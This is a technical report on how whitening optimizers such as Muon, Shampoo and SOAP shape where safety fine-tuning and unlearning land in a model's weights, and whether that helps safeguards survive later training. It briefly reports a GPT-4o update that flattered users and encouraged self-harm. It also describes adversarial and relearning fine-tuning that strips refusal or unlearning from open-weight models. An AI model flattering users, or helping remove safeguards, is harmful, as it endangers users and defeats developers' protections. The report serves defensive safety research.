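# How whitening optimizers change where safety fine-tuning lands in the weights

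## The question and the concepts it needs

In safety fine-tuning, developers train a language model to decline harmful requests or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In both stages, an algorithm called the optimizer changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps. It computes each step from the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the training error.

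Adam, for years the default optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately. Whitening optimizers, such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, treat a layer's weights as one matrix and rescale the update along that matrix's main directions, so that it has nearly the same size in each of them. Whether these optimizers change where safety fine-tuning lands in the weights is a separate question from whether that change makes the safety training harder to undo.

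### Safety fine-tuning and why it has to last

In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to give the refusal a higher probability. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the response people like less to the one they like more. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a common version meant for more subjective preferences. Unlearning aims to remove either knowledge, such as hazardous facts about pathogens, or a tendency, such as flattering the user.

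Safety fine-tuning has to survive further training mainly because anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users can remove safeguards from an open model much more easily than from a closed one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe two cases from OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Filters on a model's input and output help little, since whoever runs the model can switch them off, so the only safeguards present in every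 copy are those trained into the weights.

A closed model can face a similar problem when its owner offers fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers fine-tune the model on data they supply and use the result without holding its weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* documents one such service. OpenAI is closing its own. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Some models are available both ways. Thinking Machines released the full weights of its model Inkling and also offers fine-tuning on its own service, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An API provider can intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*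 that for open weights, only defenses built in before release remain.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that models can lose their safety training through fine-tuning on harmless data, even when no one intends it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply chain in which organizations reuse other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the original alignment training. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make undoing them require more data and training. Most current methods fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

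### What the gradient of one layer consists of

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes a vector of activations $a$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and passes on $y = Wa$. Let $L$ be the training error and $g$ the output gradient, the vector that gives how $L$ responds to each entry of $y$. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} a_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i \, a_j .$$

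For one token, then, the gradient of the whole matrix is the outer product $g a^\top$, a table of every entry of $g$ times every entry of $a$. A batch of text has many tokens, and their contributions add up:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t \, a_t^\top .$$

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) starts its analysis of unlearning from this sum. The vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$ are the gradient factors. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the layer's curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, also splits into a part from the layer's inputs and a part from gradients at its output.

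Suppose a step adds $g a^\top$ to a layer's weights, and some later text produces the activation $a'$. The layer's output on that text then changes by $g\,(a \cdot a')$. The output gradient $g$ sets the direction of the change, and the overlap between the old and new activations scales it. If $a'$ is perpendicular to $a$, the output does not change. An edit along activation directions that ordinary text also uses will therefore change the layer's output on ordinary text.

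A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the rest. Take a batch of five tokens. Four of them are common words, each with activation $(1,1)$ and output gradient $(1,1)$. The fifth is a technical term specific to a hazardous topic, with $(1,-1)$ for both. The gradient is

$$G = 4\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

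### Singular values and stable rank

Nothing in the four entries of $G$ makes it obvious that one direction outweighs the other. The singular value decomposition does. It writes any matrix as a sum, in the notation of *Spectral Allocation* (2026),

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length one, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction. For $G$ the directions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length one, and the singular values are 8 and 2. The list of singular values of a weight change is its update spectrum.

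Stable rank condenses the spectrum into one number. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) defines it as

$$\operatorname{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

with $\sigma_1$ the largest singular value. For $G$ this is $(64+4)/64$, or about 1.06: by this count the update uses barely more than one direction. The value can never fall below 1 or exceed the ordinary rank of the matrix, and it peaks when all singular values are equal, as *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

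*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes Muon as a method for the weight matrices of hidden layers only. Muon keeps the singular directions and sets every singular value close to one. Setting them to exactly one turns $G$ into the identity matrix, which has a stable rank of 2, so the technical term now counts for as much as the four common words together. Apart from the step size, Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry, so it turns $G$ into a matrix of four ones. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0 and a stable rank of 1, so the contribution of the technical term has vanished. The example favors whitening because the two directions don't line up with the layer's coordinates. If they did, the gradient would be a diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 2, and both optimizers would produce the identity matrix.

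Stable rank is also a rough count. If an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, its stable rank is 2, even though half of its squared size lies in the hundred smaller directions. Stable rank also doesn't identify which directions the update uses.

### How experimenters measure removal

Most of the evidence on durability comes from unlearning, which has the clearest experimental setup. It requires two datasets: a forget set, whose influence training should remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. In their test on hazardous biology, Sondej and colleagues used 567 texts that paraphrase dangerous facts as the forget set and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text from the same field as the retain set. To unlearn a tendency, they matched each harmful example with a harmless one that shares its prompt or context, so that the two differ mainly in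 the harmful behavior.

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. To check, the relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model again and measures how much of the removed behavior returns. In the biology test, the attack ran for ten passes over 282 further hazardous texts. The score was the highest probability the model gave to the right answers on 95 separate items during the attack, since a real attacker would keep the most successful version. Keeping the test items separate from the attack data matters because if the attacker trained on the tested facts, a high score might show only that the model can learn them again. If training on some facts brings back others, the others were probably still in the weights.

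For refusal training, the same test must instead measure how far the model complies with harmful requests after the attack. Hossain and colleagues use this measure and count only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark by at most 10%, because a compliant but broken model is of little use. Results from unlearning do not automatically carry over to refusal, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. Casper and colleagues read the current evidence as showing that filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data makes safeguards more durable, while filtering data on simpler propensities, such as refusal, does not. This evidence concerns data filtering, but it gives some reason to expect knowledge and behavior to differ under unlearning as well.

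A method could also pass the relearning test by wrecking the model. A disruption budget rules this out by fixing in advance how far a method may change the model's output on ordinary text. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities $p$ for the next token and the changed model's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

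The divergence is zero when the original and changed models agree. Sondej and colleagues stop every method once the divergence on 128 passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, exceeds 0.01. This limit is tight. If the original model gives two words a 50% probability each and the changed model gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is already about 0.01.

Comparisons between optimizers need such a budget even more than comparisons between unlearning objectives do. In the small example, Adam's matrix of ones is larger overall than Muon's identity matrix by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can therefore move the weights by different amounts, and a difference in durability between them might come entirely from the size of the change rather than its spread.

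### Two claims that can come apart

The spreading claim is that whitening optimizers spread the weight change from safety training over more directions than Adam does. The durability claim is that a change spread out this way is harder to remove. This is plausible because if an attacker's fine-tuning acts mainly along a few dominant directions, the ones in which the model's activations and gradients vary most, then any part of the safety change outside those directions should survive.

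But the spreading claim can be true and the durability claim false. Let safety training add the identity matrix to the two-by-two layer, which is the most even spread possible, and suppose that refusal depends only on how the layer responds to the common input $(1,1)$. An attacker adds a change along that one direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

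The matrix on the right sends $(1,1)$ to zero, so the layer treats the common input exactly as it did before safety training, and the refusal is gone. Half of the safety update, by squared size, is still in the weights, but in a direction that refusal never depended on. The durability claim therefore requires more than a spread-out update, because the part that the attacker leaves alone must still produce the behavior.

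Durability might also come without a whitening optimizer. Sondej and colleagues damp the dominant directions of the gradient before each unlearning update, and they attribute the lasting effect to where the edit lies, that is, to which directions the update uses. A whitening optimizer enlarges the minor directions relative to the dominant ones, but it does not remove the dominant ones, and it cannot distinguish minor directions specific to the forget set from those that are mostly noise.

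### What each kind of evidence can show

Derivations work out the consequences of an optimizer's update rule. They are exact within their assumptions, and some need very few. For example, *Spectral Allocation* states that exact whitening sets every non-zero singular value to one, which is true for any gradient. But this result describes a single step, and training adds up thousands. Suppose that in the next batch the technical term's contribution to $G$ has the opposite sign. Whitening then gives a matrix with ones off the diagonal and zeros on it, again with a stable rank of 2. Adding this to the identity matrix from the previous step gives the matrix of four ones, which has a stable rank of 1, so two even steps have produced a change along one direction.

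Measurements of stable rank differ by task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon preserved stable rank in a small language model while AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, lost it, but the order of the two optimizers reversed in a matched image model. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found a higher stable rank in attention weights trained with Muon, but this result describes the full weight matrix rather than the small change that safety fine-tuning adds to it. Spectra of either kind are evidence about the spreading claim, but the durability claim needs a relearning test.

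The cleanest controlled experiment holds the model, data, objective and disruption budget fixed, varies only the optimizer, and then attacks every resulting model in the same way. A good result still covers only the attacks that the experimenters tried, and past claims of resistance warrant some suspicion. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps.

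## Theory: what each optimizer does to an update

Adam, K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all start from the same gradient but differ in what they multiply it by before taking a step. This multiplication, called preconditioning, enlarges the update in some directions and shrinks it in others. The derivations below don't depend on any property of the training data, so they hold for refusal training, preference training and unlearning.

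Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, derive preconditioning from a trade-off. Let $G$ be the gradient of an $m \times n$ weight matrix and $\operatorname{vec}(G)$ the same numbers stacked into one long column. Let $P$ be a symmetric matrix that sets a price on movement in each direction. The optimizer subtracts from the weights the change $\delta$ that minimizes

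$$-\operatorname{vec}(G)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top P\,\delta .$$

The first term rewards progress on the training error, and the second penalizes distance. The solution is $\delta = P^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(G)$, so the step is smaller in directions with a larger penalty. If the penalty is the same in every direction, this is ordinary gradient descent.

Whitening optimizers take the price from the gradient's own covariance,

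$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{vec}(G)\operatorname{vec}(G)^\top\big], \qquad P = \Sigma^{1/2}.$$

This average runs over training batches and does not subtract the mean, so a steady gradient counts as well as a fluctuating one. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2025) explains that the operation is called whitening because multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes its covariance the identity matrix, so the gradient varies equally in every direction, like white noise.

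$\Sigma$ is too large to use directly. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its $\Sigma$ has about 281 trillion entries. Practical optimizers use approximations that need less memory and computation, and they differ mostly in which approximation they use.

### Adam

Adam keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, one number per weight. It maintains a running average $M_t$ of the gradient and another, $D_t$, of its squared entries:

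$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,G_t, \qquad D_t = \beta_2 D_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{M_t}{\sqrt{D_t}} .$$

The square, root and division act on each entry separately, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With both averages switched off, $M_t$ is $G_t$ and $D_t$ is $G_t^2$, so each gradient entry is replaced by its sign. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) uses this reduced version to compare Adam with Shampoo.

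Keeping only the diagonal amounts to assuming that the gradients of different weights are uncorrelated, as Lu and colleagues point out. This is a strong assumption in a linear layer, because the gradient for one token is an outer product, so the entries in row $i$ share the factor $g_i$ and the entries in column $j$ share the factor $a_j$.

### K-FAC and Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, takes its price from curvature. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, give a short route to its form. Subtracting an edit $Q$ from the weights changes the layer's output on an activation $a$ by $-Qa$. Let the $m \times m$ matrix $H$ describe how the training error curves as the output changes. The second-order cost of the edit on that token is then $\tfrac12 (Qa)^\top H (Qa)$. Averaging over tokens, with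 $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, gives

$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\big(H Q A Q^\top\big) = \tfrac12 \operatorname{vec}(Q)^\top (A \otimes H)\operatorname{vec}(Q).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ with the block $A_{ij}H$. One huge curvature matrix has become two small ones, an $n \times n$ matrix of input statistics and an $m \times m$ matrix for the output side. K-FAC estimates the second from the output gradients, as $H = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Inverting a Kronecker product only requires inverting its two factors, so the update is

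$$H^{-1}\,G\,A^{-1}.$$

This is a natural-gradient step, with a full inverse on each side and no square root.

In the first section's two-by-two example, the gradient had a singular value of 8 along the common-word direction and 2 along the technical-term direction. $A$ and $H$ both equal the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, which has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 along the same two directions. K-FAC divides by each factor once, so the singular values become $8/1.6^2 \approx 3.1$ and $2/0.4^2 = 12.5$. The technical term now outweighs the common words four to one, whereas Muon gave them equal weight.

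Part of that reversal comes from the approximation. Using a single $H$ for all tokens assumes that the two gradient factors vary independently, but in this batch they are perfectly correlated. The true covariance of the five token gradients is 3.2 along the common direction and 0.8 along the technical one, whereas K-FAC's product gives 2.56 and 0.16. Dividing by the true values gives 2.5 in both directions, so the update is flat. A full inverse therefore reverses the spectrum when the curvature grows with the square of the gradient's singular values, and flattens it when the curvature grows in proportion to them.

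### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo needs only the gradient matrix. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, keep two running sums, one for the output side and one for the input side:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_t G_t^\top, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t .$$

They then multiply the gradient on each side by the inverse fourth root of the matching sum, and the learning rate scales the result:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}.$$

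For the 4,096-wide layer, $L$ and $R$ together hold about 34 million numbers. Both start as a small multiple of the identity matrix so that their inverses exist. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) notes that most later implementations use running averages instead of sums. This gives old gradients less weight over time.

The fourth roots look arbitrary until one drops the history and sets $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$. Write the gradient as $G = USV^\top$, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. Then $GG^\top = US^2U^\top$, and its inverse fourth root is $US^{-1/2}U^\top$. The input side works the same way, and the product is

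$$\big(US^{-1/2}U^\top\big)\big(USV^\top\big)\big(VS^{-1/2}V^\top\big) = U\,S^{-1/2}\,S\,S^{-1/2}\,V^\top = UV^\top .$$

Each side removes half a power of $S$, so together they set every non-zero singular value to one and leave the singular directions unchanged.

Bernstein and Newhouse show that $UV^\top$ also gives the largest first-order decrease in training error among all updates that stretch no input by more than a fixed factor. Take a gradient with singular values 100, 10 and 1, and allow a maximum stretch of one. $UV^\top$ lowers the error by $100 + 10 + 1 = 111$, while the raw gradient, scaled down to the same maximum stretch, lowers it by about 101. Using the two minor directions fully stays within the limit and adds about a tenth to the decrease.

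When Shampoo keeps its gradient history, it rescales each new gradient using an average over past gradients. The update's singular values are then close to equal only to the extent that the new gradient resembles the past ones.

SOAP uses the same two matrices differently. It computes their eigenvectors $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, rotates the gradient into that basis, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back:

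$$G' = Q_L^\top G\, Q_R, \qquad N' = \mathrm{Adam}(G'), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, Q_L N' Q_R^\top .$$

Without history, the eigenvectors are $U$ and $V$, and the rotated gradient is the diagonal matrix $S$. Adam then keeps only the signs, which turns $S$ into the identity, and rotating back gives $UV^\top$ again. In the first section, Adam gave the same update as Muon only when the gradient happened to be diagonal, and SOAP rotates the gradient to make it diagonal.

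Lu and colleagues prove that idealized versions of SOAP and Shampoo coincide whenever $\Sigma$ is a Kronecker product. The practical versions differ, partly because SOAP reuses old eigenvectors to save time. Frans and colleagues recomputed them every 10 or 100 steps. Between recomputations, a new gradient is not exactly diagonal in the stored basis, and Adam's entry-by-entry scaling only roughly flattens it.

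### Muon

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does not use $L$ and $R$. It accumulates momentum, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, and replaces the momentum with its polar factor, $UV^\top$. If $\mu$ is zero, this is exactly Shampoo without history.

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the polar factor with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides the momentum by its overall size (the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries), which brings every singular value to at most one. Then it repeats

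$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X .$$

Substituting $X = USV^\top$ shows that $U$ and $V$ do not change and that each singular value $x$ becomes $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$. PyTorch's *Muon* has default coefficients of 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315 and applies the polynomial five times.

For singular values of 100, 10 and 1, the iteration starts from 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.00995. After five rounds, all three lie between 0.69 and 0.71. The polynomial is steep near zero, where it multiplies small values by about 3.4 per round. The tradeoff is that large values oscillate between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 instead of converging to 1. This hardly matters for the update spectrum, since the stable rank is still about 2.95 out of a possible 3.

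*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) analyzes a polynomial with different coefficients, $2x - 1.5x^3 + 0.5x^5$, which flattens updates less. Five rounds of it leave the same three directions at 1, 1 and 0.31, with a stable rank of 2.1. Any direction that starts below about 0.003 ends below 0.1. This threshold matters because the momentum matrices the paper reports from pretraining typically had one very large singular value and many close to zero. In some late layers, the small values shrink almost in inverse proportion to model size, so a fixed number of rounds leaves more directions small as models grow. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds. Two training runs that both report using Muon may therefore differ in how flat their updates are, most of all in the last layers of large models.

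The size of a Muon step also depends on a scaling convention. The polar factor of a full-rank $m \times n$ matrix has a typical entry of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, so without a correction, larger layers would get smaller changes per weight. PyTorch offers two corrections, one of which multiplies by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ to set the typical entry to 0.2 and match AdamW. Anyone comparing the durability of Muon and Adam training needs to know which correction was used, for the reason given in the first section about size and spread. Biases and embeddings are still trained with a standard optimizer such as AdamW, so part of the change in a Muon-trained model comes from that optimizer.

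### Why the exponent matters

Treat the columns of $G$ as samples, so that $GG^\top$ is their covariance up to scale. Multiplying by a negative power of it gives

$$\big(GG^\top\big)^{-k}\,G = U\,S^{\,1-2k}\,V^\top .$$

At $k = 0$, the update is the raw gradient. The inverse square root, $k = \tfrac12$, leaves $S^0$, a flat spectrum. The full inverse, $k = 1$, leaves $S^{-1}$, so the direction with the largest singular value in the gradient has the smallest in the update. The gradient scales with $s$ and the covariance with $s^2$, so dividing by the square root of the covariance cancels the scale, while dividing by the full covariance leaves $1/s$.

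Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, study the family $US^pV^\top$ for $p$ between 0 and 1, with Muon at the flat end. Extending it to $p = -1$ covers the full inverse as well. For singular values of 100, 10 and 1:

| Power $p$ of the singular values | Resulting singular values | Stable rank | Share of squared size in first direction | Share in last direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
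| 1 (raw gradient) | 100, 10, 1 | 1.01 | 99% | 0.01% |
| ½ | 10, 3.2, 1 | 1.11 | 90% | 0.9% |
| ¼ | 3.2, 1.8, 1 | 1.42 | 71% | 7% |
| 0 (flattened) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| −1 (full inverse) | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 1.01 | 0.01% | 99% |

The raw and inverted updates have the same stable rank, but the raw update lies almost entirely in the direction that the batch uses most, and the inverted update in the direction that it uses least. Stable rank alone therefore can't distinguish them, although they lead to opposite predictions about durability if an attacker's fine-tuning acts mainly along dominant directions.

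The inverted update also makes little immediate progress. When all three main cases are scaled to the same overall size, the raw gradient lowers the training error by about 100 units to first order, the flat update by 64, and the inverted update by 3. Natural-gradient methods use the inverted update on the assumption that the error curves sharply along the dominant directions, so a long step there would overshoot. If the curvature is mild, the update makes less progress for no benefit.

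Implementations rarely use an undamped inverse, because a singular value near zero would make the step very large. They first add a small multiple $\gamma$ of the identity, which changes each singular value of the result from $1/s$ to $s/(s^2+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 100$, the three values become about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01, and the middle direction holds 93% of the squared size. A damped inverse favors directions whose original singular values are near $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so the damping constant affects where the update goes, even if the person setting it chose it for numerical stability.

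Shampoo has been derived with two different exponents, −¼ and −½. Gupta and colleagues obtained the first from a proof about worst-case performance. They bounded the gradient covariance from above by $L^{1/2} \otimes R^{1/2}$, up to constants, and the inverse square root of that bound puts a power of −¼ on each side. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) derives the same update by fitting a Kronecker product to the curvature and taking a square-root natural-gradient step. But *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (Morwani, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) showed that the bound is a loose fit. One round of a standard algorithm for finding the best Kronecker fit produces the bound's square, $L \otimes R$, which came very close to the best fit on several datasets and architectures. The inverse square root of this better estimate puts a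 power of −½ on each side, and *Pro-KLShampoo* (Sun and Wei, 2026) adopts that version as the one that later work supports.

On a single gradient, a power of −½ on each side gives $S^{-1}\,S\,S^{-1} = S^{-1}$, the inverted spectrum. The spectrum inverts because $L \otimes R$ describes a single repeated gradient poorly, though it describes many varied gradients well. This form of Shampoo therefore favors no direction when batches vary a lot, but favors the minor directions when they are nearly identical. SOAP still returns $UV^\top$ when batches are nearly identical. Refusal training on a narrow set of similar prompts is probably closer to the repeated case than pretraining is, so a study of safety training with Shampoo should state the exponent.

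### Whose statistics the optimizer uses

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon get all their information about directions from the current gradient or earlier gradients in the same training run. The dominant directions are therefore the ones that dominate in the safety data, and $GG^\top$ contains no information about how much ordinary text uses them.

Describing these optimizers as approximate second-order methods can obscure what their gradient covariance measures during safety fine-tuning. Morwani and colleagues review the result that, for the usual training loss of language models, the gradient covariance equals a standard approximation of the curvature if one computes gradients token by token and samples the labels from the model's own predictions. In practice, Shampoo uses whole-batch gradients and the real labels from the data. When a model does not yet refuse, a refusal is improbable and produces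 a large gradient. The covariance of such gradients mostly reflects the correction under way and gives little information about how sensitive the rest of the model's behavior is.

K-FAC's factors usually come from the training data too, but the formula $H^{-1}GA^{-1}$ keeps them separate from the gradient. One can therefore compute $G$ on the safety data and $A$ and $H$ on text that the model should keep treating the same way. Dangel and colleagues already list uses for K-FAC beyond optimization, such as pruning models, merging them, and tracing their behavior back to their training data.

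Measuring the curvature on other text gives the full inverse a clear justification. When a small change $\delta$ moves the weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence on some text, the usual yardstick of the disruption budget, is to second order

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta ,$$

where $F$ is the curvature on that text with labels drawn from the model. Using $F$ as the price matrix $P$ in the opening trade-off yields $F^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(G)$, the step that makes the most progress on the safety objective for a given amount of disruption. No square root appears, and its absence is correct here, because the gradient and the curvature come from different data and there is no common scale to cancel.

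The source of the statistics can change which direction dominates the update. Suppose the safety gradient again has singular values 100, 10 and 1, and ordinary text varies along the same three directions. If ordinary text has the same dominant direction as the safety data, with eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 in each factor, the update is $(0.01, 0.1, 1)$ and avoids that shared direction. If ordinary text has the opposite profile, with eigenvalues of 1, 10 and 100, the update is $(100, 0.1, 0.0001)$ and goes almost entirely into the safety data's dominant direction, because ordinary text varies little along it. Muon returns $(1, 1, 1)$ in both cases. Whether an unlearning method takes its statistics from the forget set or from other text is therefore a central detail in the experiments on gradient factors, including those with RepSelect.

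Du and Su's Newton-Muon falls between these approaches. It multiplies the gradient by $A^{-1}$, with $A$ measured on the training data, and flattens the result. In their reproduction of a small pretraining benchmark, it reached the target in 6% fewer steps than Muon. Because both optimizers end by flattening, their updates have the same spectrum of singular values. The updates differ only in $U$ and $V$, and only when the directions in which the activations vary don't line up with those of the gradient.

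### Limits of the flattening argument

Whitening cannot give weight to a direction that the gradient lacks. Every polynomial in the Newton-Schulz iteration maps zero to zero, so a singular value of zero stays zero. The gradient from one token has a single direction, and the gradient from a batch of 50 tokens has at most 50, however wide the layer is. Momentum adds directions from earlier batches, but a small set of near-identical refusals may still supply only a few. Multiplying by Shampoo's accumulated matrices can change the directions but not increase their number.

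Adam can, oddly enough. Consider the gradient

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\-1&1&3\\-3&-1&1\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{sign}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has two non-zero singular values and a stable rank of 1.3. Muon sets both singular values to one, which gives a stable rank of 2. Adam's first step produces the matrix on the right, with singular values 2, 2 and 1 and a stable rank of 2.25. Unlike in the first section's example, Adam's step is more spread out than Muon's here. So the update rules alone do not establish that Muon spreads an update more widely than Adam. They guarantee that Muon's step is nearly flat but not how flat Adam's is, so comparing the two requires measurements. In the pretraining runs of Frans and colleagues, the largest singular value of an Adam update was about 12 times the average.

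Whitening can also amplify noise. Suppose a layer has 100 directions, one carrying a consistent signal and the other 99 containing only noise from the current batch. Exact flattening produces a stable rank of 100 and puts 99% of the squared size into noise. Sun and Wei found a similar pattern in the Kronecker factors of small language models, where a few large eigenvalues stood above a long, nearly level tail. They prove that a few real directions plus random noise would produce this shape, but that doesn't establish that the tail in real models is noise. If it is, much of the extra spread in a whitened update has nothing to do with the behavior developers wanted to train and would give that behavior no protection.

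The optimizers differ in how much they reduce the effect of gradient noise. Adam and SOAP divide the update by the square root of an average of squared gradients, which includes fluctuations between batches. If the gradient along some direction has a steady part of 1 and a standard deviation of 9 across batches, the divisor is about 9 and the average step is about 0.11, compared with 1 for a noiseless direction. Frans and colleagues call this variance adaptation and credit it with much of SOAP's lead over Muon in training speed, even though Muon's updates had flatter spectra. Muon reduces noise only through momentum, which averages some of it away, and then scales whatever remains to full size. A flatter spectrum from Muon than from SOAP could therefore mean that Muon's update contains more noise.

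Magakyan and colleagues found that discarding the weaker half of the singular directions from every update hurt pretraining only slightly, while keeping only the top tenth made it about 50% less efficient. They trained from scratch on general text, and fine-tuning on refusals might use fewer directions or more. The weaker half could also affect durability even where it hardly affects training error.

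The last limit is that flat steps can add up to an uneven total, as the first section showed. In *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze a version of Muon without momentum on matrix factorization, where the algorithm must reproduce a given target matrix. Every step moves a fixed distance that depends only on the learning rate, and training splits into separate single-number problems, one for each direction of the target. They prove that Muon reaches the target quickly even when some of its directions are far larger than others. The resulting matrix therefore has the target's uneven spectrum.

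A small example shows how flat steps can add up to an uneven total. Suppose that the training error is lowest when one direction has changed by 4.5 and another by 0.5, and that each step moves both by exactly 1. The first direction goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The second goes to 1, overshoots, steps back to 0, and keeps alternating. Each step has a stable rank of 2, and so does the total after one step, but after five steps the total is $(5, 1)$, which has a stable rank of 1.04. In a short run, Muon's total change may therefore keep the flat shape of its steps, while in a long run the objective increasingly determines the shape. Safety fine-tuning is often short, which favors the spreading claim somewhat, but whether a run is short enough depends on the learning rate and on how far the weights have to move.

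The sum of many flat updates is less flat than the individual updates, even when their directions are random and unrelated. Such a sum behaves like a matrix of random numbers, which has a stable rank of about $n/4$ for a square layer of width $n$. A Muon-trained weight change with a stable rank near 1,000 in a 4,096-wide layer would therefore be about as spread out as a sum of unrelated random updates, and it could consist mostly of noise.

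## Measurements: do whitening optimizers spread updates in practice?

The update rules determine how flat a Muon step is, but not how flat an Adam step is or what the weights look like after thousands of steps. Researchers have measured both, mostly while pretraining small GPT-style models on web text. Fewer measurements come from fine-tuning, and they are harder to interpret because the starting weights already depend on which optimizer was used in pretraining.

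### Single updates

*Spectral Allocation* compares updates in a model with 64 million parameters. At checkpoints during training, the researchers took the running average of the gradients for each of 72 weight matrices and split each average into 512 singular directions. The top direction held more than half of the squared size. Gradient descent with momentum uses this average as its update, so the update's stable rank is below 2.

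The researchers projected a real Adam update from step 1,000 onto the singular directions of Adam's running average. Relative to the top component, the other components were about ten times as large as under gradient descent, but the top one still dominated. This projection probably understates Adam's spread because it keeps only one coefficient per direction, or 512 of the 262,144 in a 512-by-512 matrix, and ignores the parts of the update that connect one direction's input to another direction's output. The Muon curve in the same comparison was not measured and is flat by definition.

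Frans and colleagues' pretraining result gives a firmer estimate. If the largest singular value of an Adam update is 12 times the average, the update's stable rank must be between 1/144 and 1/12 of the number of directions. In a layer with 768 directions, that is between about 5 and 64, whereas an update whose singular values are all equal has a stable rank of 768. The spreading claim therefore holds by a wide margin for single steps in pretraining.

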